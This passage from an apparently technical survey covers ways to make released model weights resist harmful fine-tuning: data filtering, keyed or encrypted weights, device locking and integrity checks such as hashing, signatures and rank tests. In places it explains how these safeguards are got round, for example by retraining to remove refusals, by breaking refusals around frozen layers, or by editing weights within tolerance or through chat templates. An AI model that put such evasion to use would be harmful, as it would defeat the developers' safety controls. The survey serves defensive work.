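A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A program first searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these words, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training data. For data from the last stage of training, a milder filter used a small language model to select which of these documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

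The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times what models with defences added after training could withstand. Because the filtered models had never learned the missing knowledge, fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not recover it, although it quickly undid one of the other defences.

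Other studies use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Removing tokens damaged medical knowledge as much as removing documents did, and damaged everything else less. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine.

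Glarou and Jaggi went further by training models to predict the removed documents poorly. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training on filtered data, their method takes one step that raises the loss on medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Filtered and trained against |
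|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

The advantage over filtering documents alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the largest model's pre-training tokens, and a user could train on that much text very quickly.

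These small numbers are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, perhaps mainly because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi's results offer some support for this explanation, because the model trained against medical documents still did worse than the document-filtered one on medical questions after it had caught up on predicting papers.

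How much a model has forgotten is also a poor guide to how fast it will relearn. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) constructed a model that holds no information about the forbidden data, by two standard measures, but still recovers the ability in a single training step. This is possible because models that contain the same information can respond very differently to training. A developer who filters data therefore has to fine-tune the model to test its resistance.

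Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models abstracts of biology papers along with questions about them, the models answered well. Filtering is much better at removing knowledge than at changing how a model behaves, so a model that has never read about virology can still learn to write threatening letters. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests.

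## Keeping part of the weights unreadable

The gradient gate works only if users cannot remove it. Developers can protect part of a model by withholding the plain values of some weights, or the order in which they belong. Most such schemes aim to stop people from copying a model rather than changing it, so users may still be able to retrain almost all of it even if the withheld information stays secret.

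### What a secure release would have to guarantee

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, define a weight release scheme as five algorithms:

- Train turns a dataset into weights W.
- Run uses W to answer an input x.
- KGen makes two keys, a secret one for the developer and a public one for users. Some schemes leave this step empty.
- Release uses the secret key to turn W into a released version, W′.
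- Run′ uses the public key and W′ to answer x.

The scheme is correct if Run′ matches Run's answers within a small tolerance. Yang and colleagues define security through games, as cryptographers usually do. In each game, an adversary receives certain information and tries to produce something from it. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage.

| Game | What the adversary receives | How the adversary wins |
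|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | The public key and W′ | By producing weights within a small tolerance of W |
| Efficient inference | The public key, W′ and an input | By producing the answer with less computation than Run′ needs |
| Indistinguishability | The public key, W′ and two models trained on the same data | By saying which of the two became W′ |

The efficient-inference game suits schemes that deliberately slow the released version so that the developer can reserve the fast one for authorized users. In the indistinguishability game, random guessing is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is 2|P − ½|, where P is the probability of a correct answer. An adversary who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

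Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in the indistinguishability game is also secure against weight recovery, because anyone who could recover W could compare it with the two candidates. They also prove that efficient-inference security implies weight-recovery security, because an adversary who could recover W could run it in place of the slow W′. This second proof assumes that recovering W and running it once takes much less time than a single use of Run′. If Run′ takes 8 seconds, recovery 2 and Run 1, the adversary needs only 3 seconds. If recovery takes an hour, the proof no longer applies, even though the adversary could keep using the recovered weights.

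Weight-recovery security is therefore the weakest of the three properties, and Yang and colleagues consider it insufficient in practice. It is still useful for showing that a scheme fails. For example, they found that TaylorMLP, which publishes a transformed version of some weights, did not meet its stated goal of protecting the originals.

Indistinguishability, however, may be too strong a requirement. The adversary has both candidate models and can also run the released one. If one candidate answers a question with "Paris" and the other with "Lyon", a model released under a correct scheme must give the same answer as its original, so the adversary can tell which candidate it came from. A correct scheme could pass this test only if the two candidates always agreed or the adversary were allowed too little computing time to run them.

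None of the games tests whether a scheme stops users from updating the weights. Yang and colleagues mention preventing unintended modification as a goal but do not define a game for it. Someone who downloads W′, trains all of it and removes its refusals wins none of the games, because they have not recovered W, made the model faster or identified where it came from.

A game about updates would give the adversary W′, the public key, some training data and a limited amount of computation, and ask for a changed model. The difficulty is defining a win. It can't simply be that a frozen weight has changed, because anyone can change a number in a file. One version could add a checker, so that the adversary wins if a frozen weight has changed and the checker still accepts the model. A version about behaviour could require the changed model to perform a forbidden task well and keep most of its ordinary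 abilities. This version would also need a baseline, because the adversary could ignore W′ and train some other model:

advantage = P(win with W′) − P(win without W′)

If the adversary succeeds 35% of the time with the released model and 30% without it, the advantage is only 0.05. If the figures are 90% and 30%, the advantage is 0.6, and the release has made a large difference.

### A key that rearranges the weights

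El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, publish every weight value but keep secret where some of them belong. Their "tiered language model" runs in a public configuration when downloaded. A secret key lists pairs of components to swap, such as two attention heads or two feed-forward units from different layers. The swaps move about 5% of the weights and give the model abilities that the public configuration lacks.

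Rearranging layers can change a model's output because the model applies them in sequence. If one layer doubles its input and the next adds 3, an input of 1 becomes 5. In the reverse order, it becomes 8.

Swapping parts of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer trains both configurations from the start. In the first stage, both learn from the same public text. Write g_public and g_keyed for the gradients in the two configurations. The training software then uses

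- g_keyed for the movable weights
- ½g_public + ½g_keyed for all the others

The public configuration has no control over the movable weights, so it learns to rely on the others. In the second stage, the developer freezes those other weights and trains the movable ones on private data, in the keyed configuration, to minimise

L = L_private + β × drift

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the public model's predictions have moved since the first stage. β sets how heavily the drift counts.

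Training both configurations at every step would double the compute needed for pre-training. Training the keyed one at every twentieth step adds about 5% and works nearly as well. The public model also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. For a model with 180 million weights, the key takes up about six kilobytes, 1/560 the size of a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well.

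To test whether the key could hide specific facts, El Feghali and colleagues invented 400 biographies, each listing an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the 180-million-weight model on them in its keyed configuration. The model recalled all 400 exactly with the key and none without it. They then tried random parts of the key, averaging over 100 draws for each size. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to 90% of the key and rose steeply after that, so a leaked fragment is almost useless by itself. However, they offer no cryptographic proof, and they found that private training leaves statistical traces in the movable weights. A key holder can also share the whole key, as with the secret mask in PMP.

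The key restricts access to what the developer put into the model but doesn't limit what other people can add. In another test, El Feghali and colleagues trained the public configuration on 200 of the biographies. It learned them about as fast as an ordinary model did but recalled none of the other 200, even after 100 passes. This is good evidence that the private facts stay hidden under ordinary training, but invented facts are an easy case because one person's salary gives no clue to another's. Spanish was also a private ability in one of the experiments, and the scheme doesn't make it any harder for someone with enough Spanish text to train the public model on it.

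### Removing the strongest part of each matrix

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, withhold some of the values themselves. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. LoREnc removes the largest few, usually four, and publishes the remainder. If L is the sum of the removed pieces, the published matrix is

W̃ = W − L

Suppose W = diag(10, 1) and LoREnc removes one piece, L = diag(10, 0). The published matrix is then W̃ = diag(0, 1), which maps the input (1, 1) to (0, 1) instead of the correct (10, 1).

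Authorized users get the missing part through a LoRA adapter. The developer adds L to the adapter's own change, BA, and splits the total into a small restoration key, K, and a published adapter, B′A′. Together they give

W̃ + B′A′ + K = W + BA

so a user with the key runs exactly the adapted model. The key is supposed to stay in protected hardware. The method needs no retraining and no data, so a developer can apply it to a finished model.

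Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The ordinary model scored 0.267. The published remainder scored 0.118, and its pictures had lost all structure. With the key, five adapted versions scored the same as they had without LoREnc. GPT-2 and Llama 3 produced nonsense or very poor predictions without the key and showed no measurable loss with it. Removing four pieces was not enough for Sana, a compact image generator, whose dogs and aeroplanes stayed recognizable until Ahn and colleagues removed 16.

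Authorized use added 0.19% to the number of weights and 0.40% to the computation. On a Samsung phone, one block of the image model took 0.463 seconds instead of 0.462. That test used a standard benchmarking app and apparently did not include the overhead of keeping the key in protected hardware.

The published remainder can still be trained. After one pass through 100,000 training images, its CLIP score rose from 0.118 to 0.231, about three-quarters of the way back to the original model's score. Ahn and colleagues describe this as far below the original, and they claim practical resistance, not a cryptographic guarantee. They prove that removing the largest pieces changes the matrix more than removing the same number of any others. But the size of that change poorly predicts how hard the missing part is to relearn. A rank-4 piece is the size of a small adapter, which may be why ordinary training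 makes up for so much of it.

### Encrypting a few neurons

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a user can run part of a model without being able to read it. But it is extremely slow. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowdown by encrypting only a few "core neurons" in the first layers of an image classifier.

The user runs the plain neurons normally and the encrypted ones in encrypted form. The user then multiplies the encrypted results by a random number, so the developer can't read the true values, and sends them to the developer, who decrypts them and sends them back. The user divides by the random number and runs the remaining layers. The developer therefore takes part every time someone uses the model and can cut a user off by refusing to decrypt.

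To choose the core neurons, the developer tries each neuron in a layer, keeps the one that best combines high accuracy for authorized users with low accuracy for everyone else, and repeats this until there are enough. In the encrypted layers, an encrypted neuron cannot pass its output to a plain one, so the developer must cut those connections. Cutting them barely affected accuracy in the larger classifiers.

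Ren and colleagues also tested what happens when someone replaces the encrypted neurons with blank ones and retrains the classifier on 1,000 labelled pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign pictures.

| Pictures and share of the first two layers encrypted | Authorized | Encrypted neurons missing | Missing neurons retrained | New model trained on the same 1,000 pictures |
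|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 90.8 | 55.9 | 83.6 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 90.5 | 24.9 | 58.2 | 49.9 |
| GTSRB, 50% | 94.3 | 69.0 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GTSRB, 75% | 94.3 | 38.0 | 90.4 | 91.5 |

On CIFAR-10, encrypting three-quarters of the neurons in these two layers left the retrained copy only slightly better than a new model, even though they make up 2.27% of the network's convolutional neurons. Encrypting half gave much weaker protection. On traffic signs, retraining recovered almost all of the lost performance, but a new model did about as well, so the original weights offered little advantage to protect.

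PrivDNN took 190 seconds to classify 5,000 handwritten digits with a very small network, compared with 5,647 seconds when every neuron was encrypted. It needed about 2.5 to 5 gigabytes of memory, whereas full encryption needed 151 gigabytes for the weights of a single layer. An unencrypted network of this size should take about a second to classify the same digits. Yang and colleagues consider cryptographic methods too slow for real-time use of large language models.

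Homomorphic encryption also hides a weight but doesn't stop users from changing it. Anyone who can compute with an encrypted 2 can add 0.5 to it and get an encrypted 2.5, without learning either number. PrivDNN's main design is meant for users who follow the protocol, so it doesn't need to prevent this. A developer who wants to keep weights fixed would need a separate check.

### Locking weights to a device

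A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls these environments the only pragmatic way at present to protect a language model while it runs. On phones and laptops, however, running an entire model inside one takes about 50 times as long as running it outside, according to *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

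CoreGuard leaves the weights on the ordinary graphics processor but puts their rows in the wrong order. The protected area holds the secret order and rearranges the model's internal data to match. If π is the matrix that does the rearranging and πᵀ is its transpose, the developer replaces W with πᵀW. Since ππᵀ is the identity, an input x gives the right result only after the same rearrangement:

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

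An input of (1, 2) multiplied by a column of weights (3, 5) should give 3 + 10 = 13. If the weights are reordered to (5, 3), the same input gives 5 + 6 = 11. If the protected area then swaps the input to (2, 1), the result is 10 + 3 = 13 again.

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, used a different order for each layer, so the data had to enter and leave the protected area at every layer. CoreGuard uses one order for all the locked layers and also rearranges each layer's output, so the data is already in the right order for the next one. The protected area is needed at only one point, halfway through the model. It hides the secret order by adding fresh random noise to the data before the graphics processor handles it, then subtracting the effect of the noise.

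With a 128-token input, generating each new token from Llama-3-8B takes 155 transfers totaling 636 megabytes with TransLinkGuard, and five transfers totaling 20.5 megabytes with CoreGuard. At one gigabyte per second, which the *CoreGuard* paper gives as typical for phones, the transfers for each token would take about 0.64 and 0.02 seconds respectively. The protected area does less than 0.002% of the arithmetic.

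These figures come from counting operations and data, not from timing a phone. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports running times for a related design that also combines disguised weights with a trusted execution environment. Its protected models took 1.49 times as long as unprotected ones on average, compared with 112 times for models shielded by the environment. Users would probably still notice the 49% increase.

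CoreGuard barely affects accuracy on an authorized device. The largest change was a drop from 29.0% to 28.5% on medical questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to rounding. Without the protected area, the models got every question wrong.

The lock also made stolen copies very hard to retrain. After full fine-tuning on a set of school mathematics problems, an unprotected Llama-3-8B scored 53.07% and a locked copy scored 6.22%. A model with the same architecture but none of the weights scored 4.05%, so starting from the locked weights gave little advantage. CoreGuard resisted retraining much better than LoREnc, probably because it disrupts half the model instead of removing a few pieces from each matrix. But its security depends on keeping the order secret, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in schemes that divide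 the work between protected and ordinary hardware.

CoreGuard protects a model against use away from its device but not against changes made on the device. The weights in the first half of the model are stored in their normal order, and those in the second half are readable but stored in the wrong order. The device's owner can overwrite any of these weights, and the protected area will keep rearranging data for the altered model because the design doesn't check the weights.

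### Training against a stand-in

A developer can also withhold the most important weights. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) describes a method in which the user gets the model's first and last few layers and a compressed stand-in for everything between them. The user trains the outer layers with the stand-in in place, then returns them to the developer, who combines them with the real middle layers. Xiao and colleagues call the outer layers an "adapter", although they are part of the original model and not new weights. The user does not have to share any training data.

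GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. The user trains the first two and the last two, and a stand-in of 16 layers replaces the other 44. To make it, the developer keeps some of the middle layers at regular intervals and trains them to imitate all 44. If E is the real middle, E* the stand-in and h the data that enters it, this training minimises the average of

‖E*(h) − E(h)‖²

The stand-in has to resemble the real middle closely enough to train the outer layers in a useful direction. If it is too good, though, the user can keep it and has no need of the developer's model. The results for GPT-2 XL show this conflict:

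| Test | As released | Full fine-tuning | Trained layers with the stand-in | Trained layers in the real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 23.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 28.2% |
| WebQuestions (general facts) | 1.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 19.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 40.0% | 40.7% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| SciQ (school science) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

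The returned layers improved the real model on every test, although on WebQuestions they fell well short of full fine-tuning. On SciQ and WebQuestions, the user's own copy with the stand-in scored within a point of the real model, so a user interested only in those tasks could keep using that copy. A cruder stand-in makes the user's copy less useful. For OPT-6.7B, a larger language model, Xiao and colleagues dropped layers without training the rest to imitate the originals. The user's copy then scored 8.0% on WebQuestions, compared with 23.9% for the real model with the same trained layers.

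Unlike the other schemes, offsite-tuning reduces the time and memory the user needs for fine-tuning. Combined with LoRA, it trained GPT-2 XL 6.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning and cut memory use from 39.9 to 7.2 gigabytes. The developer has to do extra work to make the stand-in, and Xiao and colleagues have not ruled out that someone could reconstruct the full model from what the user receives. *DistilLock* also aims to keep both the user's data and the developer's model private, using a trusted execution environment on the user's device.

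### What trainable layers can do around a sealed part

Offsite-tuning gives the firmest guarantee that certain weights stay fixed, because the user never has them and the developer assembles the final model. The developer doesn't need to check the user's training, as is also true of platforms that accept only an adapter. However, training just the four outer layers of GPT-2 XL, which hold about 8% of its weights, raised the whole model's score on WebQuestions from 1.5% to 19.9%. Withholding the middle layers does not limit the user to useful changes in the model's behavior.

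A developer who seals the weights that produce refusals faces the same problem. Lee and colleagues found that training the layers above a frozen block could break refusals, and sealing the block would not prevent this. Sealing the last layers instead would stop the user from adding anything after them within the protected model, but the user could still train earlier layers to send them different inputs. The gradient gate failed in this way when harmless training changed the hidden states that reached it. Sealing can replace a user's promise to leave certain weights alone, but the developer still has to show that changing the remaining weights cannot undo the behaviour that the sealed weights produce.

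## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the released weights

A developer who cannot stop users from changing frozen weights may still be able to detect changes. If a user submits the fine-tuned file, perhaps because a licence or hosting site requires it, the developer can compare it with the release to determine whether its frozen weights have changed. The comparison shows much less about how the model behaves, and the user may be running a different file.

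### Hashing the frozen tensors

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any size into a 32-byte value, called a hash. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. A published hash can therefore serve as a commitment, which lets anyone detect a later change to the data without having the original.

The developer has to hash each frozen tensor separately, because fine-tuning is supposed to change part of the file, which would change a hash of the whole file. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) describes per-tensor hashing for safetensors, a common file format that stores each tensor under a name. The method hashes the tensor's bytes, then hashes the result together with the tensor's name, number format and shape.

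A Merkle tree combines all these hashes into one. Suppose a developer freezes four tensors with hashes h₁ to h₄, and write H for the hash function. The tree is

a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(a, b)

The developer publishes the root. Anyone with the fine-tuned model can hash its four frozen tensors, rebuild the tree and compare its root with the published one. Someone who has only the second tensor can check it too, given h₁ and b. With 300 frozen tensors, checking one this way takes nine extra hashes, or 288 bytes.

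If the roots differ, the published root alone doesn't show which tensor changed. Finding it requires an authentic copy of the model or the full list of hashes. The list takes up only 9,600 bytes for 300 tensors, so a developer may as well publish it. Ali and Cassioli acknowledge that a signed list would locate a single changed tensor just as well, and that the tree's advantage is modest at the sizes they tested, all under two megabytes.

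### What a signature adds

An attacker who can replace a model file on a website can probably replace the hash next to it. A digital signature lets users detect such a swap by tying the hashes to a key that only the developer holds. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard for these signatures. The developer lists every file in the release, including weights and configuration files, with its hash, and signs the list. Signing through Sigstore, a free service, also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, so developers can spot signatures that someone else made in their name.

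Several large publishers have adopted the standard. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google built a prototype for Kaggle, its model-sharing site, that signs models as people upload them, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Fewer people seem to check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that enforcing signature verification when a server downloads a model is still manual.

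These signatures were designed to detect any change, so a fine-tuned model fails the check even if its user obeyed the mask. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) mentions hashing single tensors as a possibility, but the tool supports hashing only files and pieces of files. A developer could work around this limit by adding a file that lists the hashes of the frozen tensors and signing it along with the rest of the release.

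### Why checking a sample is not enough

It may seem wasteful to check every frozen tensor. But if a user changed one of 300 and the developer checks 30 at random, the developer will miss the change 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires checking 285. More generally, if m of N tensors changed and the developer checks k, the chance of missing all of them is

C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten changed tensors, a sample of 30 still misses them all 34% of the time. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, use the same formula to show that the number of checks needed grows in proportion to N/m, so sampling works worst against small, targeted changes.

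Hashing a whole model is fast enough that there is little reason to check only a sample of its weights. At one gigabyte per second, a computer would hash a model with eight billion 16-bit weights in 16 seconds. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although a separate pass afterwards can add up to 53%. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to re-verify models of a terabyte or more at every stage of production, but a developer checking a submitted model needs to verify it only once.

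### Masks that freeze part of a tensor

A tensor's hash changes if any of its entries changes, so it can't test a mask that freezes only some of them. With θ for the released weights, θ' for the fine-tuned ones and m for the mask, the developer instead checks whether

(1 − m) ⊙ (θ' − θ) = 0

For the three-weight model with θ = (1, 2, 3) and m = (1, 0, 1), a correctly masked step gave θ' = (0.95, 2, 2.8). The difference is (−0.05, 0, −0.2), and multiplying it elementwise by 1 − m = (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 0). If weight decay had reduced the middle weight to 1.99998, the product would be (0, −0.00002, 0) and the test would fail.

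The number format can hide a change this small. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can store only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2. Saving 1.99998 in this format rounds it back to 2, so the test passes. This is harmless because the saved model contains the released value, but it means the test checks only the saved file, not the training that produced it.

Anyone who has the original weights and the mask can run this test. To let others check without the original weights, the developer can hash the frozen entries in a fixed order and publish the hash. A checker would then need only the mask, the hash and the fine-tuned model.

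### Finding the rank of a merged adapter

Merging a LoRA adapter into a model may change nearly every weight, so the developer has to examine the difference Δ = W' − W between the fine-tuned and released weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, define three limits a developer could impose on Δ: a maximum norm, rank, or number of changed weights. The norm and the number of changed weights are easy to calculate. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values of Δ, and rounding makes these hard to count.

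Take a rank-1 adapter that adds

Δ = [0.02 0.04; 0.01 0.02]

to the matrix W = [1 0.5; 0.25 2]. The singular values of Δ are 0.05 and 0. The merged matrix should be [1.02 0.54; 0.26 2.02], but bfloat16 has no 1.02 and stores 1.0234 instead. It also rounds the other three entries. Subtracting W from the stored matrix gives singular values of about 0.049 and 0.0003, so the difference now has rank 2.

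The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real model. Rounding errors follow no pattern across the matrix, so they add a little to every direction. Suppose a 4096 by 4096 matrix has weights of around 0.02, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.000122 apart. If the errors are spread evenly between plus and minus half that gap, their standard deviation is

s = 0.000122/√12 ≈ 0.000035

The largest singular value of a d by k matrix of independent errors is about s(√d + √k), which here is 0.0045. If the adapter has rank 16 and its singular values run from 0.5 down to 0.1, the developer will see 16 large values followed by thousands below 0.0045. A tolerance of 0.009, twice the largest value expected from the errors alone, would give the correct rank.

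Standard software sets its tolerance differently. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) gives PyTorch's default as

τ = max(d, k) × σ_max × ε

where σ_max is the largest singular value and ε is the precision of the number format. For the rank-16 adapter, calculating in 32-bit precision gives a tolerance of 0.00024, so the software would count most of the noise and report a rank in the thousands. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* uses ten times the default to allow for rounding, but 0.0024 would still be too low here. Entering the precision of bfloat16 instead gives a tolerance of 16, which is larger than every singular value, so the software would report a rank of zero.

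The formula fails because it depends on the size of the difference, while the rounding errors depend on the size of the weights, which are usually much larger. *LoRA-One* (2025) found that the largest singular values of the released weights were much larger than those of the change from full fine-tuning in every layer of T5-base, a small language model. A developer can set a better tolerance by merging a few test adapters of the permitted rank in the same number format and measuring the rounding errors.

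Looking for the drop in the singular values avoids choosing a fixed tolerance. *Origin Tracer* (2025) estimates the rank of LoRA adapters from jumps in the ratio between consecutive singular values, and tests this method on 31 open models. In the example, the ratio at the drop is 0.1/0.0045, or about 22, while most other ratios are close to 1.

Full fine-tuning usually produces weight changes of much higher rank than an adapter does. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) examined gemma-2b-it, a fully fine-tuned model from Google, and found that the changes to its query matrices (part of the attention layers) had ranks between 2,039 and 2,046 out of a possible 2,048. In mistral-7b-it, the changes to some query matrices had a rank of only 2,308 out of a possible 4,096, which is still far above that of an ordinary adapter. Some of this rank may be rounding noise, but a rank-32 adapter would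 still be recognizable if the developer set the tolerance properly.

Any tolerance also allows some changes that the developer meant to forbid. In the example, a user could add a change of just under 0.009 in each of the other 4,080 directions. The combined norm of these changes would be 0.57, whereas rounding alone would produce about 0.14. The developer should therefore check the norm of what remains after removing the 16 largest directions. If the user kept the original adapter, the developer can use a better, exact test, which is to merge the adapter again with the same software and compare the result with the submitted matrix bit by bit.

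### Mismatches that do not matter

Exact comparison rejects many models whose users did nothing wrong. Ali and Cassioli's method flags a tensor if someone renames it or converts it from 32 to 16 bits. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model can run on a smaller computer. It changes almost every tensor's bytes but usually changes the model's answers only slightly.

A developer could quantize the original in the same way and compare the results, but the same quantization can produce different bytes on different computers. Liu and Tsai quantized one model on an Apple computer and a Linux one, using the same version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Three of the four formats they tried came out with different bytes because the two builds rounded a multiplication followed by an addition differently. Changing one compiler setting made all four formats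 match, but none of the 198 popular quantized releases they examined recorded the build settings needed to repeat the work.

Some quantized files also depend on statistics gathered by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these statistics for one model from the same text, 141 of its 335 tensors came out different. Fine-tuning would presumably alter the statistics further, so even a correctly frozen tensor could have different quantized values.

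Tolerating small differences is risky here too. Liu and Tsai calculated that, in a model with 1.5 billion weights, up to about two million small edits could pass as normal variation between builds. In two of three trials, a targeted edit that stayed within the tolerance changed the model's next word. The developer would do better to ask for the fine-tuned model as it was before quantization.

Reordering neurons also breaks an exact match, even though it doesn't change the model's function. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first multiplies its input by 2 and its output by 3, and the second uses 5 and 7. An input of 1 gives 2 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 41. Swapping the neurons gives 5 × 7 + 2 × 3, which is also 41, but changes the stored matrices from (2, 5) and (3, 7) to (5, 2) and (7, 3). The developer can allow for this by hashing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together and comparing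 the two models' hashes regardless of order. This wouldn't match neurons that someone had also rescaled, but ordinary fine-tuning neither reorders nor rescales neurons, so a developer can reasonably insist on the original order.

### Matching weights in a different model

A more serious error is to accept a model because every frozen tensor matches, even though something else has changed. A program that looks up each frozen tensor by name and compares it will miss any tensor the user has added. For example, a user could add a final layer that multiplies the output by −1. The three-weight model that outputs the sum of its weights would then return −6 instead of 6, even though its three weights are unchanged.

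A configuration file and program code, which are separate from the weights file, also determine how the model uses its weights. They could make the model skip a frozen layer or multiply that layer's output by zero. Chat models also have a template that wraps each message in standard text before the model receives it. Liu and Tsai cite studies in which altering only the template planted hidden behaviour.

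A developer can catch most of this by checking more than the frozen tensors. The list of tensor names should match the release, apart from any additions the developer allows. The configuration, template and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) should match their published hashes, and the developer should load the weights with its own code instead of the user's. *TAO* (2025) describes a more formal version that uses one Merkle tree for the weights and another for the model's sequence of operations. Removing or inserting an operation would change the second tree's root even if the first tree's root stayed the same.

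None of these checks replaces a test of behaviour, since the models that Lee and colleagues trained stopped refusing harmful requests even though their frozen layers had not changed. The developer still has to give the released and fine-tuned models the same harmful requests and compare how often each refuses.

### When only the answers are visible

Many fine-tuned models run on private servers, where outsiders can see only their answers. Researchers have developed several ways to identify a model from its answers, mostly to catch companies that sell access to one model and serve another.

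Model equality testing compares a sample of answers from the service with a sample from a trusted copy. The version that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If k is a score for how similar two answers are, x and x' are answers from the trusted copy, and y and y' are answers from the service, it calculates

MMD² = average k(x, x') + average k(y, y') − 2 × average k(x, y)

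If answers from the same source have an average similarity of 0.6 and answers from different sources 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The test then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the result is at least 0.2. It reports a difference if this happens in less than 5% of the shuffles.

This test often misses small changes. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared smaller models with their quantized versions, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. It did equally badly when a larger model was replaced for only a fifth of the answers. The test can also report a difference between two copies of the same model if they run on different serving software.

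*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy and ranks the service's answer among them by its probability under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) skips the 100 comparison answers and counts how many of the service's answers are very improbable under the claimed model. It sets the acceptable number by testing legitimate serving setups first.

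These tests are poorly suited to checking a mask. Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's answers, so a user who obeyed every limit would still fail. Passing does not prove compliance either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used equality testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a passed test does not certify that the reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

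Provenance tests are designed to detect whether one model derives from another, even after fine-tuning. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a model's answers are more similar to those of a suspected parent than to those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, 90% to 95% of the models the test identified as derived were derived, and it found 80% to 90% of all derived models. *Stemma* (2026) uses the original model's token probabilities to build a fingerprint, a set of prompts and characteristic responses. It then needs only text from the suspected descendant, but it assumes that nobody has adapted that model to evade the test. Either method could help a developer discover that a service runs a descendant of its model, but neither distinguishes a descendant with one changed tensor from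 one in which every tensor changed.

Testing a model's outputs cannot, in general, show that particular weights are unchanged, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a frozen at 2. A user who trains b to 6 gets a model that multiplies by 12. A user who breaks the restriction and sets a to 4 and b to 3 also gets a model that multiplies by 12, so no output test can tell the two models apart.

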